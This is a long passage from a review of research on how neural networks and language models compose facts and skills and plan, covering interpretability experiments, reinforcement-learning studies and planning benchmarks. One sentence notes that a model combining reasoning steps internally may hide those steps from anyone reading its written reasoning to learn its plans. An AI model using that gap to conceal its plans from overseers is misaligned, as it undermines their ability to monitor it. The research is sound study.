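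A study of much smaller networks suggests why the real facts helped. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It learned every fact individually, but was trained on two-step questions that used only some of them. The network learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-step training questions, even when the first had not. If it had learned the second fact only individually, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

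To find where the computation broke down, they replaced the network's representation of the linking entity (Hay, in the earlier example) with a representation of the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, so the first step was working by then, with the network representing the entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

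The failure arose in the upper layers. When the network learns the isolated fact that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers receive the word "Hay" and find "Showing", and the upper layers only have to turn this result into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to find Hay's birthplace from an internal representation of her, which the two-step question requires. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by building a network that runs the same layers twice, feeding the result of the first pass into the second. The layers that had learned to look up Hay's birthplace could then do so after the network had found Hay internally, and the network succeeded on every type of two-step question.

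This explanation fits the results from the larger models. The invented facts in the failed test had appeared only by themselves, while the real facts may have appeared in many combinations in ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can compose two facts if one of them is real, but in their experiment the real fact always came second. If the explanation from the small network carries over, a model should still fail to compose a real first fact with an invented second one. In Hadley's terms, the small network was only weakly systematic about second facts, because it could use them only in a position they had occupied before.

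### Intermediate results a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues studied newer models with a tool that looks for words the network is in a position to say, whether or not it ends up saying them. Let h be the activations at some layer and h′ the activations at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The tool measures how a small change in h affects h′ and averages this over a thousand varied texts:

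J = average of ∂h′/∂h

If W is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each word, then W·J·h gives a score for each word at the earlier layer, apart from a rescaling. A high score for "spider" means that activations like these tend to make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over many texts matters because in any one context, a pattern might lead to a word for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

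In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. It produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When a swap failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the tool may have missed part of the representation. The tool detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many concepts don't.

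The model seems to use the intermediate concept, such as "spider", before it has the answer, "8". When the researchers swapped the answers directly as well as the concepts, swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent. This is evidence against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" already contains a bit of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer without any second step.

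They also tested whether different operations use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the network changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a thought with reusable parts. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

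Finally, they removed the ten strongest of these word patterns at each token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently and classify text, but in the most severe version its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could store the intermediate results in the text. When a model combines steps without writing them out, someone who reads its reasoning to learn its plans may miss some of those steps.

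It is less clear how many steps a model can manage this way. Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down either intermediate result. The tool detected 21 first, then 42 a little deeper in the network, and 49 only in the final layers, and further interventions confirmed this order. Each of the three operations needed later layers than the one before, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't extend the chain indefinitely. Writing a result down lets the next step start again from the first layer.

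Counting correct answers to longer questions would not show how many steps a model can complete internally either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3, on questions with up to four steps. On the four-step questions that Llama 3 got right, a probe could detect the final answer at an earlier layer, on average, than any of the three entities leading to it. That doesn't look like a network working through the chain in order. Llama 3 may have taken a shortcut, or used the intermediate results before the probe could detect them. So a correct answer to a four-step question doesn't prove that the model took four internal steps. A single sum also doesn't show how long a chain Opus 4.5 can complete reliably.

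### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In all these examples, the question determines what the model has to find, but a rhyming poem gives the model more choice. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first, and a model that writes one word at a time could easily reach the end of the line without a rhyme that fits.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which described a man grabbing a carrot and ended in "grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find the rhyme at the end.

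Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed both the next line's ending and the words leading up to it. The model had used "like" to set up a comparison with a rabbit, but without those features it chose a transition that suited "habit". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect, which suggests that the model chooses the final word at the line break.

They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, whose first line ended in "light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote a line that led sensibly to the new word but no longer rhymed, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

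The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed the relevant features. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case in a newer model with their own tool. After a line ending in "night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight". When they swapped the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

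This counts as planning if we treat each word as an action, but the only effect of writing a word is that the text now contains it. Getting from "His hunger" to "rabbit" requires a lot of knowledge of English, but no knowledge of how actions change a world outside the text. On the delivery map, a closed tunnel may stop a truck sent to London, and a package left in Paris stays there until something moves it. The theorem about composed goals concerns knowledge of effects like these, and the poems don't test for that knowledge.

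### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban does have effects of this kind. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle impossible, so the player has to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network trained to play Sokoban. The network isn't a language model, and its training was model-free, with no separate predictor of the environment.

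They require more than a correct sequence of moves for planning. The agent has to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let that evaluation influence what it does.

They began with simple classifiers that read the network's activations for one square of the grid. One predicted whether the player would next step onto that square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would next leave it, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so the predictions came largely from the network's own computation. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid.

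The researchers could then watch the routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at once. In some examples, a longer route replaced a direct one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the network's routes improved during the extra time. These observations suggest that the network was evaluating its plans, though the evidence for this is mostly individual examples.

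To test whether the network's plans affected its behaviour, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They changed its activations to represent a plan in which nothing used the short route and the first move was along the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size using random patterns. The table gives the percentage of successes.

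| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Random change | Box takes long route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their results varied a lot, so the 56.2 percent in the first layer is modest evidence. The other results are strong. In the examples the researchers inspected, the whole internal route changed along with the behaviour, as one would expect if the network had made a new plan. The 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

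The theorem about composed goals leaves open whether an agent plans using the information about the world that can be recovered from its policy. Interventions on the Sokoban network show that its predictions about future moves and boxes guide its behaviour. The experiments on poems do not show anything comparable for a language model acting in a world.

The Sokoban network also differs from a language model in ways that may make planning easier. It performs three rounds of computation before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue improving a plan without writing out intermediate steps. It trained on a single game for 250 million moves. Bush and colleagues saw it adjust its routes on boards with extra boxes or with walls that appeared or vanished during play, but every new board was still made of walls, boxes and targets.

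## Whether models trained on separate skills can chain them

The Sokoban network practised whole puzzles, so it learned to push boxes and to order the pushes at the same time. It would be simpler to teach a model each operation separately and let it combine them when a task requires it. But a model that can load, drive and unload when asked to do each one may still fail to get a package to London. Small error rates add up over a long chain, and carrying out steps in sequence may also require something a model can't learn from single steps.

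### How errors add up

As with long calculations, 99 percent accuracy per step gives a chain of 100 independent steps a 37 percent chance of success, while 99.9 percent accuracy gives it a 90 percent chance. The chain length with an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 690. A gain of 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps can therefore make a system usable for jobs ten times as long.

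If errors are not independent, the same average accuracy can give very different success rates. Suppose a model again makes one error per 100 steps on average. If all its errors fall in one run out of a hundred, because it misread the instructions and got every step wrong, then 99 percent of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, none may succeed. He et al. construct a case of this kind, in which a model has to insert the numbers from 1 up to some limit, say 100, into an empty list. Suppose the model gets every insertion right except the last, which it always gets wrong. It scores 99 percent when tested on the 100 insertions separately, but it never completes the list.

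Some errors do no harm, as when a model inserts the wrong number into a list and the next instruction deletes it. A model that writes out its reasoning can also notice a mistake and go back to fix it, but going back can introduce errors too. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models on computer-generated maths problems of increasing complexity. In about 38 percent of the wrong responses they analysed at the lowest level, the model had found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

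The paper also examines how DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, went wrong when finding the rank of a matrix, which takes a long but routine series of calculations. In its wrong responses, calculation took up about 65 percent of the reasoning at the lowest difficulty level and less than 40 percent at the highest, while the share spent guessing at the answer grew. The calculations it did carry out were more accurate at the higher levels, so its failures can't be explained only by small errors adding up, and it was also doing less of the chain of calculations on harder problems.

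### Practising operations and practising sequences

He and colleagues compared two kinds of practice directly. The dependency graphs in which they draw their tasks have three shapes:

- A chain that repeats one operation, such as insertion, requires the model to stay accurate over many steps.
- A chain that mixes insertions and deletions also requires it to switch between operations.
- A graph whose branches merge requires it to retrieve results from much earlier in its working, as the crossing from Calais needs both the package and the customs papers.

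The chains used five ways of storing data, from plain lists to search trees, which keep smaller values on the left and larger ones on the right. In the branching task, the model repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half, summarises each piece, and merges the summaries. Each summary includes the largest total of any run of neighbouring numbers in that piece. In the list [2, −1, 3, 4], the best run in the left half totals 2 and the best in the right half totals 7, but the best run in the whole list totals 8. To find this, the model must add totals from two separate branches, 1 for the best run that ends at the middle of the list and 7 for the best run that starts there.

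Some copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, practised only single operations during reinforcement learning, while others practised whole chains of operations for the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. For a single operation, length means the number of items in the starting list or tree. For a chain, it also means the number of operations, so the longest tests required 30 operations on a structure that began with 30 items.

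Practice on single operations often made the model better at them, but it brought only marginal gains on chains of one repeated operation and little or none on mixed chains. On the branching task, accuracy fell quickly to near zero as the problems grew. Practice on sequences substantially improved accuracy on sequences, and the gains carried over to single operations. On mixed tasks, it helped with single operations about as much as practising them directly. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry on mixed chains with two other small models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

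The models trained on sequences got more practice per training step, because each sequence contains several operations. This may account for some of their advantage, but it doesn't explain the branching results well. All the models were already nearly perfect at the single operations in that task, so more practice at them could hardly have helped.

Even after training on sequences, accuracy on the branching task fell sharply with length. Gains were also modest when a new task needed an unfamiliar operation, such as dividing points along two dimensions instead of one, or when the researchers restated a tree problem as patients booking appointments. When He and colleagues trained a model to imitate written solutions to mixed chains, it did well at the lengths it had practised but much worse on longer problems. Performance declined less with reinforcement learning.

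They also ran a small trial with requests that a model must turn into calls to software tools. Training on 300 requests that each needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, while training on 300 requests that needed several calls worked for both kinds. This is weaker evidence about chains, because many of the calls don't depend on each other's results, as in a request for the weather in several cities. A model trained only on single calls may simply have learned to stop after one.

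### Why good parts may not make a good chain

He and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the situations included in a model's training. Suppose a truck drops off half its load in Calais and must then pick up more packages there. If every loading exercise starts with an empty truck, the model has been trained on loading, but never on loading a partly loaded truck.

To make this precise, let ε be the model's error rate on single-step exercises, and let q(c) be the share of exercises that present situation c. Let n(c) be the number of times a chain of T steps can be expected to meet c, adding up the chance at each step given no earlier mistake. If C is the largest value of n(c)/q(c) over all situations, then

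P(the chain fails) ≤ C · ε

C is smallest, and equals T, when the exercises present situations in the same proportions as the chains do. With ten steps and a 1 percent error rate on the exercises, a chain then fails at most 10 percent of the time. But if every chain includes a half-full truck once and only one exercise in a hundred does, C is at least 100 and the bound rises to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. No tighter bound is possible in this case, because a model that failed with every half-full truck and never otherwise would have a 1 percent error rate on the exercises and fail every chain.

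When two branches of a task are both ready to continue, the model has to choose which to work on. Single-step exercises never require that choice, so even a perfect score on them doesn't limit how often the model might choose wrongly.

Success on sequences can also show skill at single operations, because the first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake at that step always ruins the result, a model that completes 90 percent of its sequences correctly must get at least 90 percent of first steps right. This minimum applies to other single operations only if they resemble the ones that start sequences.

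These worst-case results show that single-step practice can fail to transfer, but they don't predict that it will. A model that had learned to load a package regardless of what else was in the truck would have no trouble with a half-full one. The small network that could look up Hay's birthplace only after reading her name had learned its operation too narrowly.

### Whether the results on reinforcement learning conflict

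Yuan and colleagues had already reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose functions. They used 25 string-transforming functions with uninformative names like "func_16". In the first stage, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct problems on single functions with the definitions in view, then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant. In the second stage, they trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the functions and tested it on compositions of the others.

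After training on single functions, the model got about 90 percent of them right. If composition added no difficulty, it should have got about 81 percent of two-function compositions right. It got less than 25 percent of those right, and almost none with three or more functions. LLaMA-2 showed a similar gap in Skill-Mix after training on texts with one skill each. After training on two-function compositions, the first model got 64 percent of them right. Its accuracy rose from 5 percent to about 30 percent with three functions, and from 1 percent to 15 percent with four.

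Yuan and colleagues argue that this was a new ability for two reasons. First, the trained model solved hard compositions that the earlier model almost never solved even with many attempts, so training did more than make occasional correct answers more frequent. Second, the kinds of mistake changed. Errors such as ignoring the composition became much rarer, and 55 percent of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems did far worse, reaching 15 percent accuracy on two functions and never more than 2.6 percent on three.

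These results agree with the first half of the asymmetry that He and colleagues reported, that practice on single operations transfers poorly to sequences. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* supports the other half. It used similar string tasks, and reinforcement learning on compositions gave the same accuracy on single functions as training on those functions directly.

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, each practised separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. Its accuracy on the separate skills often rose steeply, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points, but its accuracy on the combined problems mostly improved little or not at all. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training never rewarded combining skills. Although *OMEGA* seems to contradict Yuan and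 colleagues, the two studies agree on this point, since Yuan and colleagues' own model also failed to compose functions after practising only single ones.

However, the tests also ask for different kinds of composition. Sun and colleagues deliberately left out problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. In one of their examples, training covers the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, and the test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

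x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. To find it, a solver has to see that factors of polynomials can play the same role as factors of numbers. The notation func_16(func_15(x)), by contrast, specifies both operations and their order. So Yuan and colleagues' success doesn't imply that rewarding combined problems would have closed the gap in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues found gains of 7.5 and 15 points for two pairs of skills. The gains shrank when they replaced one or both skills in those pairs with related ones, and often disappeared or reversed when they replaced both. They conclude that reinforcement learning can help with composition when the skills are closely related.

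Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result in *Select and Improve* that is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues'. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with 11 numbers, each written as an arbitrary symbol, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The composed problems chained several of these together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next.

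The model first learned from worked solutions and then practised by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. It improved substantially with this practice if the worked solutions had included some two-part chains, but if they had included only separate problems it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the parts. Yuan and colleagues' explanation of *OMEGA* doesn't apply here, because the reinforcement learning did reward composition.

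| Study | Composed examples before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on | Gain on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Little |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Two functions | Large |
| He and colleagues | None | Single operations | Little |
| He and colleagues | None | Sequences | Large |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Two skills, separately | Mostly little or none |
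| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Chains of three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part chains | Chains of three to five parts | Large |

"None" in the second column means only that the researchers supplied no composed examples of their task. Each model had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which contains a lot of multi-step reasoning.

The way these studies reward a model may explain the remaining conflict. All four use a method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

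advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts will have at least one success in eight on about a third of problems, while a model that succeeds on 0.1 percent will have one on fewer than 1 percent of problems.

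Yuan and colleagues' model practised on two functions and could already solve a few problems with three, so it had successes to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning at three parts, with a much smaller model that had just made up to 20 passes through worked solutions to separate problems. If it almost never completed a chain, reinforcement learning had few correct solutions to reinforce. On this account, a model needs some early successes, which can come from earlier examples or from short enough practice problems. Practising on two-part chains without seeing composed examples first would test this, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't report that experiment. They conclude that, in their setting, reinforcement learning does not teach composition from scratch.

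Another of their results fits the same account. One group of models had learned to solve problems only by working backwards from the result. After training on worked solutions, they could find the starting number in nearly all problems with two to five steps. More practice on these problems gave them few failures to learn from, and their accuracy on problems with six to nine steps fell from 39 to 26 percent. Practice on the longer problems raised it to 96 percent.

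In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) train a transformer from scratch on made-up rules for rewriting symbols, so they know everything it has learned from, unlike with a model trained on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer led it to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. Training on its own correct solutions helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. This supports Yuan and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out answers a model could already produce. But the original training included chains of simple rewrites, so the result doesn't contradict Krishnamurthy and colleagues' claim that a model has to learn some chaining before reinforcement learning.

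### Joining ordinary maths problems

In this kind of training, a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model soon solved about 75 percent of its 12,000 training problems on every attempt, which left only about 3,000 that it could learn from. To remedy this, they joined problems together.

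For example, one problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the sum is 7. Another is to simplify an expression that contains the number 1. Xu and colleagues call the first answer X, replace the 1 in the second problem with Y, and specify that Y is 6 less than X. The second problem's answer doesn't change, but the solver now needs the first answer to get it.

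Easy problems become harder when they are joined. One small model solved 81.5 percent of a set of single problems on every attempt, but only 41.4 percent of the pairs made from them. Training on joined problems improved results on single ones. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, the 4-billion-weight model scored 23.3 percent after reinforcement learning on the original problems and 30.5 percent after training on pairs. It scored 37.9 percent when training moved gradually from single problems to pairs and then to sets of three. Joining also creates many more problems to train on, but this doesn't fully explain the improvement, since a set of pairs no larger than the original set still produced a score of 27.3 percent.

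Xu and colleagues also found an exception to the asymmetry. They compared a model of 1.5 billion weights with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The trained version did 2.3 percent better on single problems and 6.6 percent better on pairs. Much of the gain on pairs could come from fewer errors accumulating. If a pair requires two independent successes, and each becomes 2.3 percent more likely, the pair becomes about 4.7 percent more likely. The rest may be noise, or the model may have become slightly better at joining problems.

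Ordinary maths problems also differ from the single operations in He and colleagues' experiment. Solving |2n − 7| = 3 and adding the solutions takes several dependent steps, so a model trained on such problems practises short chains. Whether training counts as "single-skill" depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the task.

### Finding the steps

In most of these experiments, the problem specifies the operations and their order. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* studies a harder case, where a model must work out the composition from examples in its prompt. Suppose some examples turn "abc" into "cba", others turn it into "abcz", and one turns it into "cbaz". The model must recognise that the last example reverses the string and then adds a "z", and do the same to a new string.

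According to the paper, it is crucial that a model recognise the composition and match each skill to its step. A model that knows 25 operations can in principle use a few composed examples to rule out most of the 15,625 possible three-step sequences, but only if it treats the simple examples as parts of the composed one. On the shape puzzles in Compositional-ARC, o3-mini often failed to do this and applied only one of the three rules.

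In the number puzzle Countdown, the player gets several numbers and a target, and has to find an expression that uses the numbers to reach the target. This is close to planning, because the problem supplies a starting point, a set of operations and a goal, but not the order in which to apply the operations. Yuan and colleagues found that practice at composing string functions carried over to Countdown. Their model solved 35 percent of problems at the third difficulty level without having practised composed Countdown problems, provided it had first learned the basic Countdown skills.

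Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed what models learn as they practise Countdown itself. They draw each solution as a tree, in which every smaller calculation is a branch that the model could reuse elsewhere. Here are three ways to reach 10, each with a different set of four numbers:

- (2 + 3) × (8 − 6) is balanced, because it divides the work into two equal parts.
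- ((2 + 3) × 8) − 30 is deeper and left-heavy, because each result feeds the next operation from the left.
- 50 − (8 × (2 + 3)) is equally deep but right-heavy.

During reinforcement learning, the models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. They also solved puzzles with more numbers than they were trained on and found solutions with tree shapes that were not in the training data, which suggests that they were reusing smaller calculations. But they were still less reliable on right-heavy trees than on other trees of the same depth.

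All three expressions contain three operations, so they would be equally difficult if only the number of steps mattered. One possible reason for the difference is that a model writes from left to right. It can build the left-heavy expression one operation at a time, starting with 2 + 3, without settling the later operations in advance. Starting the right-heavy one with "50 −" requires first working out that the remaining numbers can make 40. Similarly, a driver who must collect customs papers in Paris before setting off for Calais needs to know this before leaving Paris.

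## How well language models plan in unfamiliar problems

A score on a planning test means little until we know in what way the problems were new. A driver who realises, before leaving for Calais, that the customs papers are in a Paris office has solved a problem that is new in only one respect, since the roads, the truck and the rules for loading are all familiar. Other planning problems can be much less familiar.

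The least unfamiliar kind of problem is a new instance of a known domain, such as the delivery job with twelve towns and nine packages. A model may be able to solve many of these with a routine it learned for the domain.

A known domain is harder for language models when every name in it is replaced. The action `(drive truck1 paris calais)` might become `(k3 o7 o1 o4)`, with the same preconditions and effects. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through states, works equally well on both versions because it never uses the meanings of the names. A language model might depend on those meanings, since in ordinary text the word "drive" is good evidence of what happens next.

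The least familiar problems have new rules. For example, every crossing to London might permanently close the port it started from. Someone who knew only ordinary deliveries would understand every word of this problem but could still strand packages in Calais.

### The case that language models cannot plan

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released *PlanBench*, a set of tests of planning and reasoning about change. Its best-known part has 600 problems from Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. Each problem has three to five blocks and needs at most 16 actions.

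Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a description of a planning domain and one solved example. It solved 34 percent of the problems. When they disguised the domain with misleading words such as "feast" and "succumb", its success rate fell to 4 percent, and with random strings it fell to 2 percent. Asking GPT-4 to write down the state before and after each action, and why the action was allowed, raised its scores only to 36 percent on the original version and 9 percent on the one with misleading words.

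*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), a later paper by the same group, reports an experiment in which GPT-4's prompt included a dictionary from the misleading words back to the ordinary ones. GPT-4 could translate between notations and solve some Blocksworld problems. If it could combine those abilities, the dictionary should have brought its score close to 34 percent, but GPT-4 reached 10 percent.

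Valmeekam and colleagues' explanation divides planning into two tasks. A planner has to know which actions exist and what they do, and it has to choose and order them so that none interferes with another. They argued that language models are good at the first task, because they are trained on so much text, and very bad at the second. This would explain why a model's plan for a wedding can look impressive, since few of the steps interfere with one another and readers forgive the ones that do.

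More training on the same kind of problem didn't help much at the time. After training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved 20 percent of the test problems. Kambhampati argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that such training converts planning into approximate retrieval from memory, so even a high score would not prove that a model can plan.

His group's *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a division of labour instead. The language model suggests a plan, and a separate program checks it against the domain's rules. If the plan fails, the program reports the error and the model tries again. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this combination reached 82 percent on some of the Blocksworld problems. The checking program contains the world model, so success shows only that the language model makes useful guesses.

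In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, while the best earlier model had solved 62.6 percent. When the problems were written with misleading words, it solved 52.8 percent, while no earlier model had reached 5 percent without extra help in the prompt, such as a dictionary. When they were written with random strings, it solved 37.3 percent. However, it solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 actions. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible in 100 problems, it identified only 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete plan for 54.

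Some much cheaper models can now solve nearly all of these problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97 percent on four sets of problems from *PlanBench*, two of them disguised. Recent models have not all improved equally, since GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than when connected to planning software.

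### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a more general argument against the new reasoning models. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255.

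Accuracy on each puzzle declined as the puzzle grew and then collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. When the prompt included the solution procedure, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same size.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that long lists of moves risk exceeding the models' output limits, and that some models' outputs included a note that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of a list of the moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

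Output limits don't explain why the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Stopping early doesn't explain the failure either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal or mistaken move came at around move 40. The successful programs are also weak evidence of planning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could have memorised the program.

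But the Apple experiment isn't good evidence that models can't find plans. If a model fails even with the procedure in front of it, its problem is carrying out a long procedure accurately. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) suggest one reason. They trained small transformers on single instructions from solution procedures and kept the rest of the work in an external memory, so that the network read only the instruction it needed. One version solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The researchers supplied the procedure, so the result shows only that a transformer can follow one for a very long time if it doesn't have to reread an ever-growing text.

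Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The team later limited the puzzle to five pairs and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

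Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model faltered at about eight disks even when asked for only a few moves at a time. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it solved three pairs easily, and it also solved 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest cases were four and five pairs when the boat held three.

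Getting 100 pairs across in a boat for four is easier than getting five pairs across in a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can row back and forth and take another pair across each time, so no actor is ever without their agent. This routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but involves no difficult decisions. With room for three, the solver has to split pairs up and keep everyone safe on both banks. The number of steps in a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much planning it needs.

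Famous puzzles have another drawback as tests. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers rewrote well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious, and every model they tested did much better on the originals. The researchers attribute this to memorised patterns. If they are right, familiarity with a puzzle can also hurt performance, because a model may give the famous answer even when the question has changed.

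### New tasks from public domains

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025, revised 2026) is the most thorough comparison of language models with classical planners. It uses 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some are far larger than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

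Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A standard checking program tested each plan, and only valid plans counted. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
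| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

These results show that some language models can plan, at least if planning means finding a valid sequence of actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner when the names were meaningful and nearly as many when they were not. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator to collect and deliver passengers.

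The results by domain are less even. The last column shows whether Gemini identified the domain in its written reasoning after the researchers replaced every name.

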